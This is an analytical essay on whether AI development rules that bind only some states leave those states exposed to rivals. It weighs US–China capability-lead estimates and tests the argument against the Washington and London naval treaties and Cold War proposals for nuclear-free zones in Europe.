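# Whether AI development rules that bind only some states leave those states exposed

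## The claim and the steps it depends on

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) development seldom bind every state that could build the most capable systems. Partial rules bind some of those states (members) but not others (outsiders). The European Union's AI Act, for example, is a regional law that sets duties for companies that put AI on the Union's market. A Chinese laboratory that sells nothing there can ignore it. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the United States signed under President Biden, is a treaty among willing states. An alliance-wide limit exists only as a proposal, debated in 2026, for democracies to slow AI development together.

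Critics of AI rules that bind only some states argue that those states give up capability that others keep, and so expose themselves to coercion, defeat or occupation. Opponents of arms control made much the same argument about battleships, nuclear weapons and landmines. The exposure claim combines several assertions, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

### Models, compute and leads

A model is the trained program behind a chatbot or a coding agent, and a frontier model is one that is among the most generally capable at the time. Developers train a frontier model on enormous amounts of data using specialised chips, often for weeks or months. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. More compute generally produces a more capable model, although better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

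A capability lead is the number of months a follower will take to reach the leader's current level. No one can observe that in advance, so evaluators look back to find when the leader was at the follower's current level. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, did this for GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capability was similar to that of an OpenAI model from December 2025, which implies a lead of about six months. In hacking tasks, it was similar to an Anthropic model from February 2026, which implies a lead of about four months.

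Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave a figure of up to nine months, after Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American laboratories made their models harder to copy. The gap looks smaller in benchmark scores. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence had measured a difference of only 3%. Closing that difference could still take months of work.

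### The claim in its strongest form

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, start from the premise that American dominance in AI is a component of national security. They write that agreements on AI safety "will never bind illiberal nations". They argue that if the United States accepts limits anyway, other states will use the time to catch up or race ahead.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the sharper version of the claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China favours AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party can prevent their enforcement in China, so a treaty would restrain only the United States. The second is that China is behind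 in models and in the hardware to run them, and a follower gains whenever the leader slows down. Dodge and Hochberg also argue from the Cold War that a state that cheats on a weapons ban keeps learning about the weapon after states that obey the ban have stopped. They propose instead that the United States move as fast as it can and deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent.

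A third statement of the case, *AI Dialogue with China*, comes from the R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer works. It distinguishes two ways a treaty can hurt the states that keep it. One is open exit, as when Japan withdrew from the interwar naval limits. The other is secret cheating, as when the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. The institute argues that the secret cheating was worse because the compliant states had no warning.

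Much of this concerns a state that signs an agreement and then defects. A state that never joined has no promise to break, and members know from the start that they should watch it. They can still misjudge how far its AI development has advanced.

Historical evidence gives the critics some independent support. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that states keep to limits mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led the other to commit violations too, and one-sided restraint was rare. Morrow studied conduct in wartime, though, which differs from peacetime research. Lamberth and Scharre also hold that partly successful agreements can still make the world more stable.

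### Relative gains

The critics' reasoning has a long history in international relations theory. Suppose a treaty would spare two rivals a dangerous accident but halve the leader's lead, with no loss to the follower. Both would be better off with the treaty, but the leader may still refuse it because the follower gains more and could one day use the difference against it. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated this problem of relative gains at length in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*.

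How much relative gains matter depends on the number of states competing. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) used a formal model to show that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but that the effect weakens when more than two compete. Grieco objected that the model's assumptions let Snidal avoid the problem. Frontier AI is close to the two-state case, because the United States has built every leading model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 and China is the rival that American critics have in mind. Relative gains may well explain why a government would refuse to sign, but whether signing would put it in danger depends on whether the rival can do anything with its gain.

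### Five steps

For any particular rule, the exposure claim is true only if all of the following hold:

1. The rule lowers members' capability below what they would otherwise have had.
2. The outsider does not hold back too.
3. The outsider can turn the gap into military or coercive power.
4. Nothing else protects members, such as allies, other weapons or economic leverage.
5. Members cannot recover in time after they notice.

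If any one step fails, the conclusion does not follow. A rule that does not reduce members' capability opens no gap, and a real gap is harmless if the outsider cannot use it or if something else deters the outsider from trying. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A one-in-three chance of coercion would still be ample reason to reject a treaty, so this arithmetic does not refute the argument. The steps can also hold or fail together, since an outsider that sprints leaves members less time to recover. But a critic who has shown only that rivals will not sign has supported just one of the five steps.

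Whether a rule lowers capability depends on what it restricts. A cap on training compute lowers it directly, while a duty to test a model before release may delay the release by only weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, point to China, where every public-facing service must pass a security assessment and register before deployment. More than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025, and Chinese developers closed much of the gap with the United States under that regime. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that heavy rules can make a young industry rigid, and they cite Europe as a warning.

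They cite the same Chinese rules as their main reply to the claim that American regulation would be unilateral disarmament. The rules are weaker evidence than they suggest, because an assessment before public release governs what reaches consumers but does not stop a laboratory from training a stronger model or an army from using one. They also note that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chip, which is better than anything made in China, and they infer that the country is not in an all-out sprint. But Lohn (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that the Communist Party accepts shortages now in order to build a domestic market, and may fear relying on technology that a rival could cut off in a crisis. So China does hold back on chips, but for reasons of industrial policy, and it could stop once its own chips are good enough.

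In September 2026, three US security agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Several of China's leading laboratories dispute that their progress depends on distillation, but Dodge and Hochberg believe that at least DeepSeek's does. If they are right, their argument that slowing the leader speeds the follower's relative advance is somewhat weaker. A developer that depends on copying can close a gap quickly but will find it much harder to pull ahead, and a slower leader gives it less to copy.

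The step from a lead in AI to power has the least direct evidence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AI with general human-level ability would alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive tools in more hands. Cyber operations are the most concrete case so far. Dodge and Hochberg cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code to attack about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. This is a real military use of AI, but an odd example of a capability gap between states, since the attackers were using an American product.

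A lead in one field may not carry over to another, either. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had beaten the top American models in tests of front-end coding. Within days, British and American government testers found in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, which matter more for coercion than front-end coding does.

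States bound by a partial rule could have other protection, some of which the critics themselves describe. Dodge and Hochberg list the inputs that the United States and its allies control, from lithography machines to advanced packaging, and cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years. They present withholding these inputs as the alternative to an agreement, but members of a partial rule could do both. Their control is imperfect. Singapore has charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese entities have sought the same chips through cloud services. China has leverage too, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. A state that slows its AI laboratories also keeps its nuclear weapons and alliances, though a sufficiently capable AI might weaken them.

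Whether members can recover from a slowdown depends on timing. Suppose they lead by seven months and halve their pace while the outsider keeps its own. Their lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 14 months. A six-month slowdown shrinks the lead by three months, which may be tolerable, but an open-ended one would eventually eliminate it. Members can also write an exit into the rule. Before they ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it. Such an exit helps only if members notice the danger early and can rebuild faster than the outsider can exploit its advantage.

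### Three harms

"Falling behind" can mean losing a commercial lead, being coerced, or being occupied, and people arguing about AI treaties often switch between these meanings. American firms have lost business without a treaty restricting them or anyone threatening the United States. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model caused Nvidia's market value to fall by about $589 billion in a single day, though no international rules limited American developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, rose from under 2% of traffic on the platform OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

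To coerce a member, an outsider must credibly threaten an attack that the member could neither stop nor retaliate against, such as a cyberattack on its power grid. Occupation requires far more, including troops, transport, supplies, and a willingness to face whatever the victim's allies might do. AI could improve all of these, but a few months' lead in software does not provide them. Dodge and Hochberg come closest to a concrete case when they mention Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan. McBride and Thierer mostly describe lost innovation and influence, which may be serious, but a further argument is needed to show that these losses create a danger of conquest.

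### Limits on developing AI and limits on possessing weapons

Most arms control restricts things that a state has or builds for war. Limits on AI development differ in ways that mostly support the critics' argument. AI is a general-purpose technology. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity and say that banning all of it would have been like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". A state that scraps a missile gives up only that weapon, but one that stops training frontier models may also give up better medicines, cheaper software and economic growth. Joining therefore requires a greater sacrifice, and the temptation to stay outside is stronger.

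AI can also spread in a way that warships cannot. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program), nobody can recall them. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. Members and outsiders can use each other's published models equally easily.

The hardest part of checking compliance is counting what each state has. McBride and Thierer observe that nuclear weapons need rare, costly or bulky components, which inspectors can track. The R Street Institute finds no equivalent of naval tonnage in AI, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. Dodge and Hochberg note that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. An inspection thorough enough to be certain might also expose commercial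 and military secrets. Lamberth and Scharre see a partial solution in computing hardware, which is physical and which states could restrict. Restricting it would let members limit how much training takes place, but it would not show them what a finished model is for, and better methods would keep increasing what each chip can achieve.

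## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1938

Warships are much easier to count than AI models, and after the First World War the leading naval powers agreed to limit them by weight. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It covered every major navy of the time. But Japan, the member American naval officers most feared, later left the treaty and seized American islands that it had kept unfortified. The London treaty of 1936 covered only some of these powers from the start, because Japan and Italy did not sign it.

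### The ratios and Article XIX

The Washington treaty's main limits applied to capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The first three figures form a 5:5:3 ratio, which also applied to those powers' aircraft carrier limits. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns over 16 inches in calibre, and with a few listed exceptions no member could start building one for ten years. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

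Japan's strategists doubted that three-fifths of the American tonnage was enough to win a war in the Pacific. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan accepted that limit in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not turn their Pacific islands into naval bases. Article XIX, which contained the promise, barred new bases and fortifications in the territories it covered and froze existing repair facilities and coastal defences. It covered American islands in the Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. It also covered Hong Kong and British islands east of 110° east, but not Singapore. Japan accepted the same freeze on Formosa (now Taiwan), the Bonin Islands, the Kuriles and several other island groups.

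Within three months William Howard Gardiner, an American writer on naval affairs, attacked the bargain as "virtually complete disarmament by the United States in the Far East" in an article available from Teaching American History as *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922). Gardiner argued that, if war came, Japan's fleet would need only about two weeks to capture Guam and most of the Philippines. Without a base in the region, the American fleet would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, however many battleships it had. Guam is 3,300 miles from Hawaii, and Manila is another 1,500 miles beyond it. Winning a base back would take the United States about three years.

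Events came close to this forecast. Japanese forces captured Guam on 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. They entered Manila on 2 January 1942, although the island fortress of Corregidor, at the mouth of Manila Bay, held out until May. American troops did not return to Guam until July 1944, after its people, about 21,000 Chamorros, had lived under occupation for more than two and a half years.

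### Guam after the treaty lapsed

Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty was no longer in force when Japan captured Guam in December 1941. Japan had given notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, and under the treaty's terms this notice ended it for every member on 31 December 1936. The United States was therefore legally free to fortify Guam for almost five years before the Japanese attack.

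The House of Representatives declined to use that freedom at Guam, according to *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (1944) by Senator David Walsh, who chaired the Senate's naval committee. The book reproduces the findings of a board under Admiral Arthur Hepburn, which reported in December 1938 that Guam was "practically defenseless" against a major power. The board believed that a strong fleet base there would make the Philippines practically immune to an attack in force. The Navy then asked for only $5 million to pay for a breakwater, dredging and seaplane ramps. On 23 February 1939 the House struck the money out by 205 votes to 168. *Defence of Guam* (1939), a dispatch in the Wairarapa Times-Age, reported that the House did so because it considered the work provocative and almost certain to alarm Japan.

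The $5 million would not have paid for any fortifications. Admiral William Leahy, the Navy's senior officer, told senators that making Guam difficult to capture would cost about $80 million, and making it really safe about $200 million. The Navy proposed neither, and Walsh points out that Congress never voted on fortifying the island. TimeGhost's *Island bases get approval* (1941) reports that a congressional committee approved $4.7 million for bombproof shelters and harbour works in February 1941. An admiral testified that this was nearly the same project Congress had already rejected twice.

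Supporters of Gardiner's charge can reply that the earlier years were the important ones. In December 1919 the Joint Army and Navy Board had recommended fortifying Guam against any force an enemy could bring, and the Hepburn Board said that the treaty ended those plans. *Guam Our Western Outpost*, a January 1940 U.S. Naval Institute article, adds that Japan pressed the agreement so effectively that by 1932 the United States had removed the guns it had mounted on Guam in 1917 and 1918. Article XIX did not require their removal, since it froze defences at their existing level and allowed worn-out weapons to be replaced. The treaty therefore seems to have influenced American policy beyond its terms.

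But Guam was weak before the treaty. According to the same article, the cost of a base had deterred the United States since the first plans for one. The forecast of a two-week campaign also predates Article XIX. A December 1921 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past attributes it to Hector Bywater, a British naval writer, who expected an unfortified Guam and the Philippines to fall in that time if the American fleet was elsewhere.

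In *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, a 1966 doctoral thesis, the historian Ernest Andrade regards it as certain that Congress would not have paid for the western Pacific bases the Navy wanted even without the treaty. No one can prove that, but Congress's record on ships supports it. According to figures Walsh quotes from a Senate debate, between the Washington conference and the start of 1929 Japan laid down or funded 125 naval vessels, Britain 74 and the United States 11, excluding small river gunboats. The treaty allowed the United States to build many more. Walsh, who wanted a bigger navy, thought that talk of leading the world to disarmament had made the country complacent. If he was right, the treaty weakened the United States more through its effect on politics than through its limits. That effect is hard to separate from the effects of the Depression and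 of President Hoover's strong personal opposition to naval expansion.

It is also doubtful that fortification would have been enough. Britain built a major base at Singapore, which Article XIX did not cover, and Japan captured it in February 1942. Britain also enlarged Hong Kong's defences after the treaty lapsed, and Hong Kong fell on Christmas Day 1941. Both comparisons are imperfect because Japanese troops reached Singapore and Hong Kong from the mainland, whereas Guam is a remote island that the Hepburn Board thought a garrison could hold until help came.

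### What the ratios cost Japan

A limit most disadvantages a state that would otherwise have exceeded it, and in the 1920s that state was probably Japan. The United States scrapped seven battleships and four battlecruisers that were under construction, but Andrade doubts that Congress would have paid to finish them. Andrade thinks that even if it had, Japan would probably have built well beyond three-fifths of American battleship strength.

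Gardiner thought that Japan needed the treaty more than the United States did. In 1922 Japan was spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy, while the United States was spending less than a tenth of its federal revenue, and Gardiner believed that limits might save Japan from ruin. Japan could hardly have kept up with an American government determined to build warships, but no such government held office in the 1920s.

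The ratios also kept Japan's fleet too small to threaten the American mainland. Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes the diplomatic historian Arthur Tiedemann, who judged that a 40% inferiority in capital ships and carriers made a successful Japanese invasion of the eastern Pacific unlikely. He also judged that the ban on fortifications made American operations in the western Pacific extremely difficult. The treaty thus made both countries' home territories safer but left America's distant colonies exposed.

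The American navy adapted to the lack of bases. The historian John Kuehn describes in *Agents of Innovation* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2009) how the treaty pushed the navy to modernise its battleships and plan for mobile bases with floating dry docks. In a review of the book, also titled *Agents of Innovation*, Pearlman (2010) accepts Kuehn's argument that the treaty stopped battleship construction yet left the navy stronger by 1941, but admits that such a claim is never easy to prove.

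Once the treaty limits ended, American shipyards could expand the navy on a scale that Japan's could not match. Walsh records that an act of May 1938 raised the navy about 23% above its treaty strength, and that another in July 1940 increased its authorised strength by about 70%. But warships take years to build. The Navy began the battleship *North Carolina* in October 1937, and it entered service in April 1941. Few of the ships that Congress authorised in 1940 were ready when Japan attacked, so the expansion came too late to protect Guam and the Philippines.

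The ratios also did political harm. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended them, with some changes, to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In Andrade's account, that treaty was a major factor in the militarists' victory over civilian government in Japan. According to Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*, a Japanese Admiralty official was still complaining of "the yoke of the ratio system" in February 1938. Limits that a rival resents can therefore make it more hostile, a danger not covered by the exposure claim. Andrade nevertheless concludes that the naval treaties generally improved American security.

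### The escalator clauses of 1936

Japan demanded a navy equal to the British and American ones and walked out of the next naval conference when they refused. Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty without it on 25 March 1936. *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (Davis, 1936), the chief American delegate's account to the Senate, named two "regrettable but unavoidable omissions": Japan and Italy had not signed, and the treaty did not reduce any country's total tonnage.

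The second omission protected the members. The treaty limited the size and guns of each ship but not the number of ships, so members could answer an outsider's building programme with a larger one of their own. They also had to tell one another what they planned to build each year and give the details of each ship at least four months before construction began.

An escalator clause lets members exceed a limit if an outsider exceeds it. The 1930 treaty had one, but no member invoked it. The 1936 treaty had several, which worked in different ways (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

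Article 4 of the new treaty limited the guns of capital ships to 14 inches. If any party to the Washington treaty had not agreed to that limit by the time the new treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the maximum became 16 inches. The increase was automatic, so no member had to accuse Japan of anything or prove what it was building.

The 35,000-ton limit on each capital ship could also rise, but that took longer. Article 25 applied when a non-member authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's limits. A member that thought its security required a response had to tell the others exactly how far it meant to depart from the limits, and why. The members then had to consult and try to keep the departures small. Unless they agreed otherwise, each could exceed the limits three months after the first notice, so no member could veto another's response.

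### Fourteen inches or sixteen

Britain had wanted the smaller guns, mainly to save money. Andrade reports that in 1934 Britain even proposed battleships of 25,000 tons with 12-inch guns, which the Americans rejected. American planners distrusted Japan and disliked the 14-inch limit. The automatic clause was meant to address their concern.

According to Matthew Wright, a historian writing on the website Navy General Board, Britain armed the first two battleships of its new *King George V* class, from the 1936 programme, with 14-inch guns. The Admiralty expected Japan to refuse the 14-inch limit and hoped to give the 1937 ships 16-inch guns. But heavy guns took so long to make that Britain had to order them by late 1936, several months before Japan's deadline of 1 April 1937. Japanese diplomats would not reveal their decision early, so Britain ordered 14-inch guns for three more ships. When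 Japan refused in April, all five ships of the class were already committed to the smaller gun.

The United States was working to a slightly later schedule and under different industrial constraints, so it was able to switch its *North Carolina* class from 14-inch to 16-inch guns and then design another class around the larger gun. Britain had the same clause and faced the same outsider, but could not use the clause in time. An earlier deadline might have prevented this problem.

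In April 1937 some in the Admiralty suggested building an extra ship around four 15-inch gun mountings that had been in storage since the 1920s. The idea went no further at the time, but it shows how badly Britain's limited capacity to make heavy guns was holding it back. Britain could make little use of its legal right to build until its factories caught up.

### The limit rises to 45,000 tons

Time reported that the three members heard early in 1938 that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships. That February they sent Japan identical requests for information and assurances, and Britain warned that without them it would invoke the treaty and build larger ships. Japan refused on 12 February. Papers Past's *Details Refused* reports that Japan complained the request implied a breach of treaties it had never signed, and offered to discuss limits on total tonnage first. Papers Past's *Navy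 Strength* reports a further reason from naval circles in Tokyo, that a country with a weaker navy had to keep its plans secret.

The members began formal talks on 31 March without waiting for proof. On 30 June they signed a protocol that raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and kept the maximum gun calibre at 16 inches, less than five months after the first notes. On the day of the signing, the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted (Hansard, 1938). Britain promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, partly because its home dockyards could not take much wider ships. France had said that it would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons.

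The agreement survived the raising of the limit. Germany, which already had a separate naval agreement with Britain, signed a similar protocol on the same day, and the Soviet Union signed one in July. Italy, which was outside the agreement in 1936, acceded in December, as the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records. But Wright judges that only Britain, France and the United States felt obliged to keep to the limits in practice, and that the democracies lacked evidence solid enough to accuse anyone of cheating.

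### What the delay cost

Japan had begun the *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before the members asked about its plans. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. Wright reports that Britain and the United States believed Japan's new battleships would be at least 43,000 tons. The members were right that Japan had exceeded their limit, but they badly underestimated by how much. Even their new limit restricted them to smaller ships with lighter guns.

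The delay hurt Britain most. Its five newest battleships had lighter guns than their American counterparts throughout the war. In mid-1939 it laid down two larger ships with 16-inch guns but never finished them, though it might have done so had it started earlier. The United States lost less. Its *Iowa* class was designed to the 45,000-ton limit, although early sketches for a faster battleship had come out at just over 49,000 tons.

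None of this decided the war at sea. Japanese aircraft sank the *Prince of Wales*, one of the five British ships, on 10 December 1941, eight days after it reached Singapore, and bigger guns would not have saved it. Other ships of its class used their 14-inch guns to help sink the German battleships *Bismarck* and *Scharnhorst*. Japan completed two ships of the *Yamato* class, and American carrier aircraft sank both before either had fought an enemy battleship. The treaty's members were partly lucky, because in 1936 few admirals expected aircraft to matter more than the size of a battleship's guns.

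## Proposals for nuclear-free zones in Cold War Europe

Members of the naval treaties feared that an outsider would build bigger versions of the ships they had agreed to limit. Proposals to remove nuclear weapons from parts of Europe raised the fear that a ban, even one that treated both sides alike, could weaken the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the Western alliance led by the United States, more than the Warsaw Pact, the alliance led by the Soviet Union. NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset what it believed were the Warsaw Pact's stronger conventional (non-nuclear) forces.

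Poland proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone for Central Europe in 1957, Finland proposed one for the Nordic countries in 1963, and an international commission proposed a corridor along the East-West border in 1982. Governments never set up any of these zones, so no one could test the prediction that they would lead to occupation. NATO kept its nuclear weapons in West Germany and the Soviet Union did not invade, which is consistent with the weapons deterring an attack but also with Moscow never intending one.

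### The Rapacki Plan

On 2 October 1957, Poland's foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed to the United Nations General Assembly a nuclear-free zone consisting of Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and West Germany. A Polish memorandum of 14 February 1958, reproduced in CVCE's *The Rapacki Plan (Warsaw, 14 February 1958)* (2012), gives the full terms. The four states would not make or import nuclear weapons, or let anyone else keep the weapons or their launchers on their territory. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union would remove nuclear weapons from any forces they had there, and the nuclear powers would promise not to use such weapons against the zone. Inspectors would check compliance on the ground and from the air. Each state could make its own declaration instead of signing a joint treaty, probably to spare Western governments from signing one with East Germany,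 which they did not recognise.

The historian Ryan Musto writes in the Wilson Center's *Polish Perspectives on the Rapacki Plan for the Denuclearization of Central Europe* that Poland pursued the plan because it wanted American nuclear weapons out of West Germany and more independence from Moscow. But Rapacki (1958) recorded in *File Note of Foreign Minister A. Rapacki* that the February text came out of consultations in Moscow.

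The United States had already decided against the proposed nuclear-free zone. On 21 January 1958 the State Department described its reaction as "heavily negative" in a secret telegram to its NATO mission, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Vol. X, Part 1, FRUS, 1958-60*. Since 1954 NATO's strategy had called for nuclear weapons among the troops facing the Soviet army. The department argued that without them the Soviet advantage in conventional forces would be overwhelming. It also thought American voters were very unlikely to tolerate keeping large forces in Germany without such weapons.

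The argument depended heavily on the forecast about American troops. As long as they stayed, an invader would still have had to fight the United States, which had many nuclear weapons elsewhere, so West Germany would have lost much of its protection if they went home. The department offered no evidence for the forecast, but American support for keeping troops there did prove fragile. Bowman (1985), in *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, recalls that during the Vietnam War many Americans, including the Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, wanted a substantial withdrawal from Europe. Their reason was the war's cost, and the nuclear weapons were still in Germany at the time.

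The department also objected that the plan would entrench the division of Germany and place limits on only one NATO member. It saw some advantage in having Western inspectors in Poland and Czechoslovakia, but not enough to justify the risk.

Britain rejected the plan in a note of 17 May 1958, which Hansard reproduces. The British government said that any nuclear reductions in Central Europe would have to come with measures to lessen the Soviet superiority in conventional weapons, all under effective inspection. This left room for a zone on different terms. In Washington, according to Polish diplomatic reports that Musto describes, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles opposed the plan, but three of President Eisenhower's advisers liked it. The three, who included General Alfred Gruenther, the commander of NATO's forces in Europe until 1956, thought that a neutral Central Europe would weaken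 Soviet influence there.

Rapacki then changed the plan to meet the main objection. Under the new version, governments would first freeze nuclear weapons in the zone at existing levels, then remove them as they cut conventional forces. Broms (1989), in *Proposals to Establish a Nordic Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone*, reports that the Western powers remained opposed. They also rejected a 1962 version open to any European state and a 1964 proposal for a freeze alone. The conventional imbalance was therefore probably not their only reason for refusing. But they could reasonably have worried that a freeze would stop NATO's nuclear build-up at once while the Soviet troop cuts were still only promised.

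### The conventional balance

Neither the American telegram nor the British note gave figures for the Soviet advantage. Later estimates did, and the size of the gap depended on what the analyst counted. Heritage Foundation's *The Conventional Arms Balance, Part 3* (1986), a paper from an American think tank that wanted NATO to spend more on defence, gave these figures for Central Europe:

| | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
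|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 1.2 million | 1 million | 1.2 |
| Divisions in place | 57 | 26 | 2.2 |
| Main battle tanks | 29,000 | 10,000 | 2.9 |
| Combat aircraft, excluding bombers | 7,400 | 3,000 | 2.5 |
| Divisions after 30 days' mobilisation, adjusted for strength | 192 | 115 | 1.7 |

The foundation warned that such counts were only a rough guide. Warsaw Pact divisions had fewer soldiers than NATO's, and more than half of the Pact's combat aircraft were interceptors, which mainly defended its own airspace. The foundation thought an attack along the whole front would require a three-to-one advantage, which the Pact did not have. But the Pact could still mass enough armour at a few points to break through.

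If the Pact attacked without reinforcing first, 25 Soviet and East German divisions would meet 22 NATO divisions, and the foundation expected NATO to hold for at least a few days. After several weeks of Pact mobilisation, NATO would be hopelessly outnumbered. NATO's own Military Committee was more pessimistic, warning in May 1985 that, on current trends, the alliance's conventional forces would not hold out long enough for governments to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

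Warsaw Pact governments denied that they had an advantage. Talks on reducing forces in Central Europe opened in Vienna in October 1973, and Bowman reports that the Eastern side claimed the two alliances were already equal. It saw the Western demand for larger Eastern cuts as a disguised attempt to gain an advantage. Western negotiators replied that the Pact had more soldiers and tanks, and that geography also favoured it because Soviet troops who went home could return quickly overland, while American troops would have to cross an ocean.

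Some people in the West also thought that NATO overstated its weakness. A contributor to The New York Review of Books wrote in May 1983 that Soviet superiority had been much exaggerated and that the West could correct the imbalance more cheaply than most people supposed, but accepted that the Soviet side was ahead in some weapons. In a November 1982 debate (Hansard, 1982), Lord Belstead, a British minister, agreed that the Russians would have a vast superiority in ordinary troops if all nuclear weapons disappeared. NATO was probably right that it was behind, but it remained uncertain whether the gap was large enough for a quick conquest.

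NATO's nuclear threat had meanwhile become less believable. Bowman argues that the Soviet build-up from the early 1970s ended the alliance's nuclear superiority and increased the Warsaw Pact's conventional advantage. NATO needed the threat more than it had in 1958 but had less reason to expect Moscow to believe it.

### Finlandization

A zone might have harmed West Germany even in peacetime. With no nuclear weapons and perhaps no American troops on its soil, its government might have begun to defer to Soviet wishes. Western commentators called this Finlandization. Finland had fought two wars against the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1944, and in 1948 it signed a treaty of friendship and mutual assistance with the Soviets. It kept its elections and market economy but avoided foreign policies that Moscow might consider hostile. Musto lists the neutralisation of West Germany among the dangers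 that Western governments saw in the Rapacki Plan.

Finlandization is hard to prove, because a government that accommodates a powerful neighbour may be afraid of it or just want good relations. The contributor to The New York Review of Books replied to such fears that "it takes two to make a successful act of intimidation", and that smaller powers than West Germany had stood up to more serious threats. But the essay was about Soviet nuclear missiles, which the contributor thought Moscow was very unlikely to use. A threat to send in tanks would have been more credible, so the reply is weaker against NATO's main argument.

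Finland's history only partly supports the critics. It had a long border with the Soviet Union and no Western ally, and the 1947 peace treaty prohibited it from having nuclear weapons. It adapted its foreign policy to Soviet concerns, but the Soviet Union did not occupy it. However, West Germany was a much more valuable target and might have fared worse.

### Kekkonen's Nordic zone

In May 1963, Finland's president, Urho Kekkonen, proposed a Nordic nuclear-free zone covering Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Norway. None of them had nuclear weapons or wanted other states to store any on its territory, so Kekkonen argued that a zone already existed in practice. He wanted the four countries to turn their separate policies into a shared commitment.

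Some Nordic states would have given up more than others by making the commitment. Finland and Sweden were neutral and, in Broms's view, had nothing to lose. Denmark and Norway belonged to NATO and could change their policy of banning nuclear weapons. Norway's government told parliament in 1982 that joining a zone would mean giving up the option of accepting nuclear weapons in wartime. The zone might therefore have greatly affected Norway's defences in a war, though it would have changed little in peacetime.

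Danish and Norwegian leaders said they would need something in return. They often suggested that the zone should include the Kola Peninsula, a part of the Soviet Union near Norway that held many nuclear weapons. Broms thinks they probably chose this condition because they were certain the Soviet government would refuse, which it did. In 1974 the Soviet Union instead offered to promise not to use nuclear weapons against members of a Nordic zone. The Western nuclear powers did not match the offer.

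Kekkonen revived the proposal in a speech in Stockholm on 8 May 1978, partly because of cruise missiles, which would probably cross Nordic airspace in a war between the alliances. The new, more specific version would let the great powers take part in the negotiations from the start and require the nuclear powers to promise not to attack the zone with nuclear weapons or send missiles over it. In October 1980 the Norwegian diplomat Jens Evensen surprised the government in Oslo by supporting a zone along these lines. In an August 1981 opinion poll, 53% of Norwegians favoured a Nordic zone and 28% opposed it.

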